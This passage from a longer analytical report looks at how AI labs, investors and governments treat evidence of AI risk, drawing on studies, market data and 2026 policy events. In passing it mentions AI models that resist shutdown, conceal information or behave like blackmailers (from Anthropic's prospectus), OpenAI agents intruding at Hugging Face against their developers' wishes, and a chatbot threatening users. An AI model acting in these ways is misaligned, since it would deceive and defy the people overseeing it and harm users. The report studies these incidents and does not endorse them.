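The signatories said they carried on because each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. If this is right, much of what looks like denial at the labs is the other possibility that Bénabou's model leaves out, in which people accept the facts and race anyway. The explanation is also convenient for the signatories, since it blames each lab's pace on the others.

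### Why known failures mislead

Journalists and investigators mostly study ignored warnings that turned out to be right. Warnings that a company heeded seldom become news, because nothing happened, and neither do most mistaken warnings that it ignored. Famous failures are therefore weak evidence that companies usually ignore warnings, since the same failures could occur at a company that nearly always listened.

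The three companies below are invented. Half of the sound warnings that each one ignores lead to a public accident.

| | Careful company | Careless company | Careful company, ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound warnings in a year | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Share heeded | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Sound warnings ignored | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Public accidents | 1 | 5 | 10 |

Investigators would find an ignored warning behind every accident at all three companies. Accident counts distinguish the first company from the second, but they make the third look worst, even though it heeds warnings as well as the first. To judge a company fairly, an outsider would also need to know how many warnings it received, and no frontier lab is known to publish that number.

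False alarms matter too. If p is the chance that an alert is serious, H the harm if it is and C the cost of stopping, then stopping is worthwhile when

p × H > C

If a monitoring tool raises 200 alerts for every serious one, and staff cannot tell them apart, they should stop only when the harm from a serious problem would be more than 200 times the harm from stopping. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many alerts came before the one on 27 June. But the staff on call had traced that alert to something the agents were doing, which makes their decision harder to defend.

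In February 2019 OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, a warning that is still famous although little came of it. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recalls that some researchers thought this was a wise precaution and others dismissed it. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Those who had dismissed the warning were no worse off, and a fair count of people who ignored warnings would have to include them as well as the executives who responded with a deadline.

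The record can also make companies look better than they are, because it omits any finding that a company successfully hides. Companies that search hardest for their own failures look the worst. OpenAI has the largest known number of incidents with misbehaving models, including some that it missed at the time and that were found in a review of old records. A company that did no such review would not have had those incidents to report.

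### What developers put first

One way around this problem is to study ordinary work instead of accidents. *The Perils of Agency* reports interviews with 35 IBM developers from different product teams who were building AI agents for uses such as customer support. Each developer rated how relevant various risks were to their own product. The researchers then picked five of the relevant risks at random and asked the developer to rank them and explain the order. They counted how many developers gave each kind of reason and how many described each obstacle to reducing risks.

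| Reason to rank a risk higher | Developers | Obstacle to reducing risks | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent would do its task badly | 14 | Extra engineering work | 22 |
| Users would lose trust or stop using it | 13 | Someone else's responsibility | 15 |
| It could fail seriously once in use | 12 | The agent would become less useful | 12 |
| Legal or financial penalties | 11 | Other business priorities | 10 |
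| Clients or business goals required it | 9 | Lack of time | 9 |

Lack of time, the obstacle closest to the OpenAI executives' reply, was the least common of the five. The finding closest to resistance was that 14 developers ranked some risks lower because they trusted their system. One said his team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore". He might be right, but the study did not test his claim. Other developers did the opposite of what wishful thinking would predict. One, for example, ranked leaks of confidential data as more urgent because nobody fully understood how to prevent them.

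The sample comes from one company, and everyone in it had already worked on reducing risks, so it probably leaves out the developers who care least about them. Three of the researchers who analysed the interviews worked for IBM at the time, although colleagues from outside the company helped settle the findings. An IBM developer also has far less at stake in a test result than an executive with a frontier model to launch.

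The second most common obstacle could matter at any large company. One developer said, "I'm the tech guy," and thought regulatory problems were for the organisation to deal with. Another had found a weakness in a tool that belonged to a different team, which did not consider it a priority. Several people can hear a warning and believe it without any of them thinking it is their job to act.

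## How investors have treated unwelcome findings

An investor who believes bad news can act on it within minutes by selling, unlike a developer who thinks a problem belongs to another team. Investors in AI have faced evidence that the technology will earn less than they hoped and evidence that it is dangerous. They have reacted quickly to the first kind, even when it was weak. Their response to the second is much harder to interpret, because an investor gains little by acting on it.

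### Evidence that AI will earn too little

On 27 January 2025 shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%, wiping out almost $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any American company. A week earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for the model R1 was built on at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. If good models needed so few chips, Nvidia might sell fewer.

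DeepSeek had published that cost in December, so investors took a month to react. The delay could mean that they were avoiding the news, or just that they don't read technical reports from Chinese labs. Optimists then argued that cheaper AI would lead people to use more of it, and therefore to need more chips. Shareholders who had lost money had a motive to believe this argument, but it has held up well. By July 2025 Nvidia was worth $4 trillion, more than before the fall.

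*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from a project at MIT, claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The press picked it up in August 2025, and on 19 August Nvidia's shares fell 3.5% and those of the software company Palantir fell more than 9%. The report may not have been the only cause, since Sam Altman had said a few days earlier that investors were overexcited about AI.

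The MIT team had interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. The 95% figure referred to tools built for a particular task. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into regular use. So roughly one in four of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, although news outlets ran headlines saying that 95% of pilots were failing. By contrast, about 40% of organisations reported that they had deployed general chatbots. The figures came from interviews rather than company accounts, and the project that produced the report was developing technology for AI agents, which it recommended in the report.

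Investors may have reacted to even less evidence in February 2026, when share prices fell after an essay by Citrini became widely read. The essay, written as a memo from June 2028, described a scenario in which AI destroyed white-collar jobs and, as a result, consumer spending. Discussing the episode in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), David Beckworth said only that the timing fitted.

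The market fell on these occasions, so investors as a whole were not in firm denial. But every share that a worried investor sold had a buyer, and the buyers may have been explaining the evidence away.

Revenue growth has since supported the investors who bought. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, to $16.8 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears*. This doesn't refute the MIT report, which was about what customers gain from AI rather than what they pay for it, but customers who gained nothing would presumably stop paying eventually.

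Investors who dismissed the warnings of 2025 have so far been right about demand, but they could still be wrong about returns. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025. It lost another $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly because bonds convertible into its shares had risen in value. The company says it made an adjusted profit in the third quarter.

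### Owning AI without deciding to

Many people with money in AI have never weighed any evidence about it. In CNA's *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026), the finance lecturer Marta Khomyn estimates that about 44% of an S&P 500 index fund depends on how well AI does. Six technology companies accounted for 57% of the index's gains between April and the autumn. Switching to bonds avoids less of this exposure than it used to, because AI companies had issued about $466 billion of them in 2026 by the time Khomyn wrote, more than four times the previous year's pace.

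In Bénabou's model, one condition for collective denial is that people have large holdings they can't easily get out of. But a teacher whose pension fund tracks a stock index isn't in denial, since she has probably never seen the evidence about AI, and the fund would buy the same shares whatever she thought of it. Any denial would have to be among people who choose what to buy, such as fund managers, venture capitalists and individuals who pick their own shares.

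### Anthropic's prospectus

Prospective shareholders received an unusually blunt warning on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed the prospectus for its initial public offering. About 94 of the 335 main pages covered risks, compared with 64 about the business. Anthropic said that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned of models that resist shutdown, conceal information or behave in ways resembling blackmail.

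The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both rose that day, and The Straits Times credited the filing. The indexes could have risen without investors dismissing its warnings of catastrophe. More than a third of S&P 500 companies were due to report earnings that week, so investors had much else to consider. The prospectus also contained new and welcome revenue figures, whereas the warnings were old. Amodei had published similar ones in September, and a price should only move on information that investors don't already have.

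Analysts mostly treated the warnings as a point in the company's favour. James Ooi of Tiger Brokers thought they showed that managers were aware of the risks, and said they would do more good than harm in the long run. Serena Lim of Phillip Securities Research expected investors to demand a higher return from AI companies in the near term. Both work for firms that earn money when people trade shares. Kenneth Goh of UOB Kay Hian, another broker, could not recall a major American prospectus with similar warnings, though Uber had disclosed in 2019 that one of its self-driving cars had killed a pedestrian.

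The warning is weaker evidence than it looks because the company had a legal motive to include it. John Coffee, a securities lawyer at Columbia, told Hindustan Times that once regulators approve a company's disclosures, those disclosures limit its liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. A sensible lawyer would therefore advise including the warning whether the company put the danger at 1% or at 20%, and an investor who skimmed those 94 pages may have given them about the right amount of attention.

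### Why investors bought

Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available in Anthropic's IPO, according to a PitchBook analyst quoted in The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). In September, Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital had co-led Anthropic's latest funding round, had dismissed worries about the listing, saying "the market knows how to price risk".

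Paul Kedrosky, an investor and MIT fellow, gave Channel 4 News a darker explanation. Partly joking, he compared the share sale to the last plane out of Saigon, a final chance to make money "before something even worse happens". People who buy for that reason are not in denial, because they want the shares precisely because they believe, or half believe, the warning. Someone who expects AI to take her job could sensibly buy shares in the company that would profit.

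The share price since then has shown little about what investors think of the danger. Anthropic sold the shares at $83, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading, 19 November. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* that they were down to about $86 on the second day. On 24 November they fell below the offer price, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*. The shares had been sliding since they were first traded, so there is little reason to attribute this drop to Axios's account of staff disputes over unreleased models, published the same day.

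Anthropic's shares reached a low of $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $106.45 on 30 November, the day the company announced its training delay, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026). By 3 December they were just over $121. finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (2026) links the recovery to Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive. Huang had resigned the week before the listing, and AI shares in general had dropped. Because Anthropic's share price rose by more than half in eight days over a change of leadership at another company, it is a poor measure of investors' beliefs about extinction.

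### Why a calm price need not mean denial

Even a perfectly rational market might ignore the risk of extinction when it prices shares. Suppose that in ten years an Anthropic share will be worth $200 and a government bond will pay $100, provided that people are still alive. Let p be the chance of extinction before then, and m the value today of a future dollar to someone who lives to spend it. Leaving aside other risks,

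share price ÷ bond price = [(1 − p) × m × 200] ÷ [(1 − p) × m × 100] = 2

An investor who raises her estimate of the chance of extinction from 1% to 50% has no reason to swap a share for a bond or cash, because extinction would make all three worthless. Gerstner's confidence is misplaced here, since the market cannot price this risk into one share rather than another.

An investor who believes AI could cause human extinction can't easily bet on it, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. The nearest substitute is to bet that other investors will become frightened first, which would pay out while everyone is still alive. That bet requires good timing, so she could lose money for years even if she is right about the danger.

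Selling 100 shares wouldn't make her safer either, because someone else would own them and Anthropic would train the same models. Khomyn describes AI safety as a public good, since each lab gets the rewards of moving fast but bears only a fraction of the harm from a disaster. This is even more true of a shareholder. Even a very large shareholder would struggle to change the company's course, because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share and an independent trust appoints most of the board.

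Investors still need to consider smaller disasters. If an AI system crippled a hospital network, Anthropic could face ruinous lawsuits, and its shareholders would survive to bear the losses. David Sacks has talked of the "mother of all product-liability lawsuits". Politicians might also freeze data-centre construction. These dangers matter when comparing Anthropic's shares with government bonds, because the shares would lose far more value.

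### What interest rates might reveal

If the risk of extinction can't show up in the choice between shares and bonds, it might still show up in the choice between saving and spending. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + (1/σ)g

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, σ measures how willing people are to shift their spending between years, and ρ measures how much they discount the future, including for the chance that they won't be alive to see it. People who expect to be far richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save now, so lenders become scarce and interest rates rise. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and the explosive growth of 30% a year that some people expect from AI gives 31%.

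Some evidence suggests that people behave like this. In the online post where they first made the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But evidence from individuals facing their own deaths may not apply to a whole market facing a disputed risk.

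On 31 March 2026 Halperin put the American 30-year real rate at 2.75%, far below 31%. It was the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He concluded that markets don't share San Francisco's expectations about how soon AI will transform the economy.

That conclusion is sound for confident predictions of imminent upheaval, but less so for moderate ones. Suppose there is a chance q that within T years saving will have become pointless, because everyone is either dead or fabulously rich. A bond that pays out after T years is then worth only 1 − q times as much as before, and its yearly interest rate must rise by about

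−ln(1 − q) ÷ T

| Chance that saving becomes pointless | Rise in the 10-year rate, if it could happen within 10 years | Rise in the 30-year rate, if it could happen within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |
| 50% | 6.9 percentage points | 2.3 percentage points |

If investors believed there was a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years, the effect on the 30-year rate would therefore be smaller than many of its ordinary movements. The rate rose by 1.15 percentage points between the end of 2022, when it was 1.6%, and March 2026. If AI were the only cause, the formula would imply about a 29% chance of extinction within 30 years. Halperin thinks monetary policy is a more likely explanation for the rise in rates since the pandemic. Companies borrowing to build data centres have probably added to it.

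Economists also disagree about whether the formula gives the right sign. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled a world in which the richest households will control most AI labour, so everyone races to build up wealth beforehand and interest rates rise. A year later Maresca built a different model in which AI pushes the safe interest rate close to zero even as growth jumps from 2% to 11%. In the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Maresca advises caution about inferring the market's expectations from bond yields. Low rates might mean that investors don't expect AI to transform the economy, or that they do and are worried about losing out.

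### Bond yields around model releases

Researchers can look at how interest rates change when news about AI arrives, which avoids having to judge the level of rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors never thought about transformative AI, long-term yields should have been unrelated to these dates.

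Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall came in the two weeks or so before the release, perhaps because outsiders had already tried some of the models. To check that this wasn't luck, Andrews and Farboodi measured the changes around 5,000 sets of random dates. The result is suggestive but not overwhelming. After allowing for the number of bonds tested, chance alone would produce so strong a result about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side, and 13% of the time in a window of 30.

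Andrews and Farboodi also used Metaculus, a public forecasting site, to sort the releases. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer at the time of 17 releases and further away at the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the first group but did not rise around the second. Andrews and Farboodi found that the second group may not have been bad news, because the average probability on another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040, rose slightly even around those releases. The difference in yields therefore need not mean that investors ignored disappointing releases because they wanted to believe in fast progress.

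It is much less clear what investors came to believe. In the standard model, a fall in yields means that investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome less likely, which is an odd response to evidence of faster progress. If they thought an extreme outcome less likely, each release would have cut their estimate of its yearly chance by about a tenth of a percentage point, and 30 releases by nearly three points. Andrews and Farboodi concede that these numbers may seem surprisingly large and discuss other explanations for the fall in yields. AI might enrich people who save most of their money, or it might make bondholders expect to lose out. It might also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, although the cost of insuring that debt showed little consistent change. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), however, Daniel Björkegren finds that yields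 rise around the release of models that anyone can download and fall around other releases.

Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) introduced an earlier version of the study, which covered fewer releases, and answered its title question "No". In the 2026 version, yields still fall, but Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. The fall in yields can support either answer, depending on whether one asks if investors respond to AI or if they expect it to make the world richer. It cannot show whether they respond as much as they should.

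### Telling denial from indifference

An investor who thinks AI might kill everyone but sees no point in trading on that belief owns the same shares as one who refuses to believe it. It would be easier to tell them apart by how they react to AI accidents that people survive.

An indifferent investor would ignore evidence that bears only on extinction, but she would still react to evidence of lawsuits, bans or failed products, because those would cost her money. After an accident like the intrusion at Hugging Face, she should be willing to pay less for shares in the lab responsible and should want a higher interest rate on its bonds. If prices moved much less after such accidents than after equally surprising good news, denial would be a better explanation than indifference. To test this, researchers would need forecasts made beforehand to judge which news was equally surprising, and enough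 accidents to average out the noise from events like Huang's resignation.

Researchers could also ask investors directly how likely a serious AI accident is, in an anonymous survey that rewards accuracy on questions that will have answers within a year or two. Indifferent investors should give about the same probabilities as informed people who own no AI shares. Lower probabilities among owners wouldn't prove bias, though, since people who think AI is safe are more likely to buy the shares.

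Researchers could get around that problem by studying oversubscribed share sales. When customers order six times as many shares as are available, a broker could draw lots to decide who gets them. Winners and losers would all have wanted the shares and would differ only by luck. Researchers could then show both groups the same safety report and ask how convincing they found it. If winners were more critical than losers of an alarming report, but not of a reassuring one, owning the shares would probably be the cause.

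## How governments have treated evidence of AI risk

Governments have more power than shareholders to act on fears about AI because they can take a model off the market. The US government did this to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Three months later, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

### How regulators acquire a stake

Officials can adopt AI developers' view of the technology without taking a bribe or noticing any pressure. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues report 17 interviews from early 2024 with AI policy experts from outside the companies that develop general-purpose AI. The experts described agenda-setting (influencing the questions that policymakers ask) in 15 interviews, direct lobbying in 13, influence through academics in 10, and companies' control over information in 9. For example, companies regularly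 told officials that the United States had to avoid regulation to win an arms race with China.

Government also depends on the industry for expertise. A former congressional staffer said that companies preferred to argue over technical details, where an outsider is at as much of a disadvantage as someone disputing the military's own statistics. This dependence can mislead even an unbiased official. If a company shows her nine tests that went well and leaves out three that didn't, she can weigh the nine fairly and still end up too confident.

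Seven of the interviews covered a subtler influence, the status of technology executives and engineers. One expert said that some politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". But nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry the way some financial regulators had with the firms they oversaw.

Even without industry influence, a government that has publicly committed to a policy can have a stake in dismissing evidence of danger, because that evidence also suggests its own judgement was poor.

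Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so lobbying for a good rule does not count. Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy had reached that point, though many worried about it. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which is the motive Sacks suspects. One of the three thought this strategy made no sense when training a model already cost billions.

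Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) see more regulatory capture. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they searched news coverage of major AI events for signs of corporate influence. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they found 27 patterns, similar to the methods of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News stories can show which methods companies use, but not what officials would have decided without that influence.

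New regulation may not solve the problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who rush to regulate a technology they don't understand will turn for help to the dominant companies, which have a stake in the rules.

### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive AI models write and follow safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, writing that regulation must be based on empirical evidence and science. He also objected that the bill singled out large models, although a smaller one could be just as dangerous in some settings. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had urged him to veto it, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

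Someone who doubts that AI is safe can still want strong evidence of risk before governments act. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 other researchers argued in 2024 that governments should require such evidence before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. They wanted research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. If a poisoner can find the same recipe in a library, banning a chatbot from giving it will inconvenience many people for little added protection. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton added that nobody can give a meaningful probability for disasters caused by human-level AI, because there are no past cases to check it against.

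Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that industries have often used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They invite readers to guess the sources of three quotations that are hard to tell apart: one from Lofgren's letter about SB 1047, one from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, and one from a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with its campaign of delay, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

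The resemblance to arguments once made about tobacco and climate change is a reason to be suspicious, but an honest sceptic facing a false alarm would use the same words. Those two cases are famous because the warnings were right. In 1977, by contrast, Congress required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it had caused cancer in rats, then dropped the requirement in 2000 after researchers found that the mechanism didn't apply to people.

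A stronger argument in the reply by Casper and colleagues is that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. They can train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but the subtler associations that remain are harder to detect. Many tests meant to measure safety turned out mostly to measure general ability. Harms outside the West get less attention because few of the researchers live there. Dangers without precedent leave no data. Lawyers advise companies against putting known dangers in writing, because the documents could lose them a lawsuit. A government that waits for evidence may therefore wait a long time even if the danger is real.

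Casper and colleagues therefore separate rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is the first kind of rule and requiring a nutrition label is the second. They accept that poor evidence can justify delaying a ban, but argue that it is a reason to introduce the equivalent of labels sooner. One of their 15 goals is a government institute to study AI. Nine would make developers document things such as risk assessments, security and shutdown procedures, and two would open those documents to the public and the courts. The other three cover whistleblowers, incident reports and labels on AI-generated content.

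Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 researchers who had asked for strong evidence had undisclosed ties to companies, including Meta. Those ties don't affect whether the researchers' argument is sound. In 2025 the same 17, with three others, restated their case and disclosed many such interests. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had exploited uncertainty, and they called for laws requiring AI companies to disclose more about safety. By then they and Casper's group agreed on much of what governments should do first.

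### Two ways to be wrong

A government can err by waiting when a danger is real or by acting when it isn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI might help criminals do $100 billion of damage. Restricting the models would prevent all of it but cost $20 billion in lost business. Making companies report their tests and accidents would cost $0.1 billion, but the earlier warning would prevent only a tenth of the damage. The table gives the total cost in billions of dollars.

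| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 |
| Require reports | 90.1 | 0.1 |
| Restrict the models | 20 | 20 |

If p is the probability that the danger is real, waiting costs 100p on average and requiring reports costs 0.1 + 90p. Reports are better than waiting when

0.1 + 90p < 100p

which is true whenever p is above 1%. Restricting the models is the cheapest choice only when p is above about 22%. A government that put the danger at 5% would be right to ask for more evidence before restricting models, and wrong to ask for more before requiring reports. In practice reports achieve nothing if nobody reads them, and an agency without technical staff may have to ask the industry what they mean.

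Politicians don't bear these costs in the same way as the public. Suppose a politician expects voters to blame her for all of the lost business, but counts only a quarter of the damage from a disaster because she expects to leave office before most disasters could happen. She will prefer restrictions to waiting only if p is above 80%. She might therefore demand overwhelming evidence even if she shares her critics' beliefs about the danger, so her demand alone doesn't show that she is biased about it.

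Waiting for evidence makes more sense if good evidence will arrive before the damage does. It often will for cybercrime, where small attacks tend to come before large ones, but for the worst dangers the first conclusive evidence might be the catastrophe itself. The newsletter Transformer therefore recommends if-then commitments, in which companies or governments decide in advance what they will do if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. People can agree to such a commitment even if they disagree about whether the evidence will appear, because it requires no action until the evidence does. The commitment has to be binding, though, and OpenAI was rewriting its own as its Astra model approached the limit.

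### The US government in 2026

Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in January 2025. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he took more than 16 months to issue a fuller order of his own. By then Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos because of its hacking ability, and officials had drafted a plan for labs to let the government test powerful models before release.

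Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but cancelled at the last minute. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had pressed him overnight to drop it. Trump said he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, Newsday reported. On 2 June he signed a similar order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It cut the review period from 90 days to 30, which Politico called a victory for the industry, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

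This is good evidence of industry influence. Whether it was capture depends on whether 60 more days of testing would have made the public safer. Labs could have refused the testing anyway, since both versions were voluntary. Under the June order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are powerful enough to qualify. The order does not mention models that escape their developers' control.

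Sacks had stepped down as AI czar in May but still co-chaired the president's council of technology advisers. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said the following week that there was "very little evidence" of the imminent catastrophe cited to justify intervention. He also said the administration was open to evidence, and put Mythos at the level of a cyber weapon. These views are compatible, because someone can believe that AI helps hackers while doubting that it will destroy humanity.

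Sacks was less careful about evidence that AI is good for jobs. In a television interview, he cited one month's report of 172,000 new jobs to rebut fears of mass unemployment, and credited AI with many of them. A national total cannot show how many jobs AI created or destroyed. Demanding strong proof of harm while accepting weak proof of benefit is resistance in the sense used here, although people are usually less careful about evidence on television.

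On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing, his Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newly launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It told Anthropic to block access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, and Anthropic disabled the models for everyone to be sure of complying. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Amazon and other companies had warned that people could bypass the models' safeguards. Amazon's warning is more credible because it is a large investor in Anthropic. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The government also asked OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

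In August the White House decided not to publish its framework for testing models. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether the reason was national security or a wish to avoid outside comment. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it. Secrecy may stop attackers from learning what the tests cover, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials respond to the results as planned.

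Five days after that letter, and two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also insisted that he wasn't playing down the risk, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026). He took credit for having stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which implies that there was some danger to stop.

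Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, argues that President Trump sees the AI boom as his own achievement and warnings about AI as an attempt to deny him his place in history. But Mint notes that Trump often uses "hoax" for claims he disputes, so his use of the word may reflect his politics more than his view of the evidence. On 29 September he and technology executives agreed on voluntary safety standards that included independent audits. He would have had little reason to do that if he thought the danger was imaginary, unless he wanted to calm the public.

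### The administration's reasons

In June Sacks estimated that China was only six to nine months behind the United States. If Chinese labs won't slow down, a long American delay could give them the lead without making the world safer, and could make it more dangerous if those labs are less careful. Someone who takes AI risk very seriously could therefore oppose strict rules. But this argument is about the downsides of acting, not the likelihood of the danger, so it cannot support calling the danger a hoax.

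Sacks also argued in September that new regulation was unnecessary because developers would be liable if their products caused harm. Liability spares governments from having to predict which dangers are real, because courts can judge the damage afterwards. But it deters less when the damage could exceed what a company is worth, and no court could enforce it after human extinction. For example, a company worth $100 billion that runs a 10% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage would cause an average of $100 billion in damage but pay an average of only $10 billion.

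Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the task force on "super intelligence" that Trump announced in October, told Curi, in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026), that laws based on today's knowledge would soon be obsolete and would have unintended consequences. This is a sensible objection to a list of forbidden AI abilities, but a weaker one to rules that make companies report what they find, since those would keep the government's knowledge up to date.

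Trump and Sacks gave conflicting accounts of why AI companies wanted regulation. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them, while Sacks suspected that the labs wanted rules because the labs would benefit. The two men may simply disagree, but since they reached the same conclusion from opposite premises, it is reasonable to wonder whether they settled on it before they had reasons for it.

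### Which evidence changed policy

Evidence about hacking seems to have changed American policy more than other evidence of AI risk. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) presents the June order as a sharp break with the past. CHRO Association's *Trump administration reverses course increasing oversight of AI* attributes the change to models such as Mythos, and possibly to the approaching midterm elections. Ten days after the order, warnings about weak safeguards led to the export controls. In both cases, officials could act without believing anything about superintelligence. The danger was specific, experts could demonstrate it on a computer, and it fell to agencies that already dealt with national security.

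Expert predictions of catastrophe had much less effect. The administration could argue that it consistently acts on demonstrated dangers rather than forecasts. But its main argument against regulation is also a forecast, since no country has ever lost a race to build superintelligence. Treating that prediction as settled and the prediction of lost control as a hoax looks like a double standard. In the administration's defence, countries have often used new technology against their rivals, while no machine has ever taken power.

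OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face in July was a better test of whether the administration was open to evidence, because it was a real case of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. The government made no visible change for two months, but the intrusion may have had some effect on the September accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up controls to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways".

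The accord came two weeks after the hoax posts and may have been a response to voters. A poll taken just before the accord found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). The accord is voluntary, although according to the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), Trump called it morally binding.

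Officials within the administration also disagreed about oversight. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael feared that rules would slow development or reduce competition. The government's mixture of denial and intervention could therefore come from different officials prevailing at different times, even if none of them changed their mind.

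### The European Union and China

The European Union passed a broad AI law, the AI Act, in 2024 and then delayed some of its requirements. In July 2025 a spokesman for the European Commission ruled out any pause. In November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It said the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. Separate requirements for developers of general-purpose models, which had begun in August 2025, stayed in force.

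The Commission's decision was about cost and readiness, and it did not claim to have learned that automated hiring was safer than it had thought. The decision is therefore poor evidence that officials were resisting evidence of risk. However, an expert told Wei and colleagues that 77% of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with companies or their representatives. Two experts mentioned Cédric O, a former French official known as a critic of technology companies. He later co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption that would have helped it. His interest in the company may have changed his view, or he may have wanted Europe to have a strong AI company all along.

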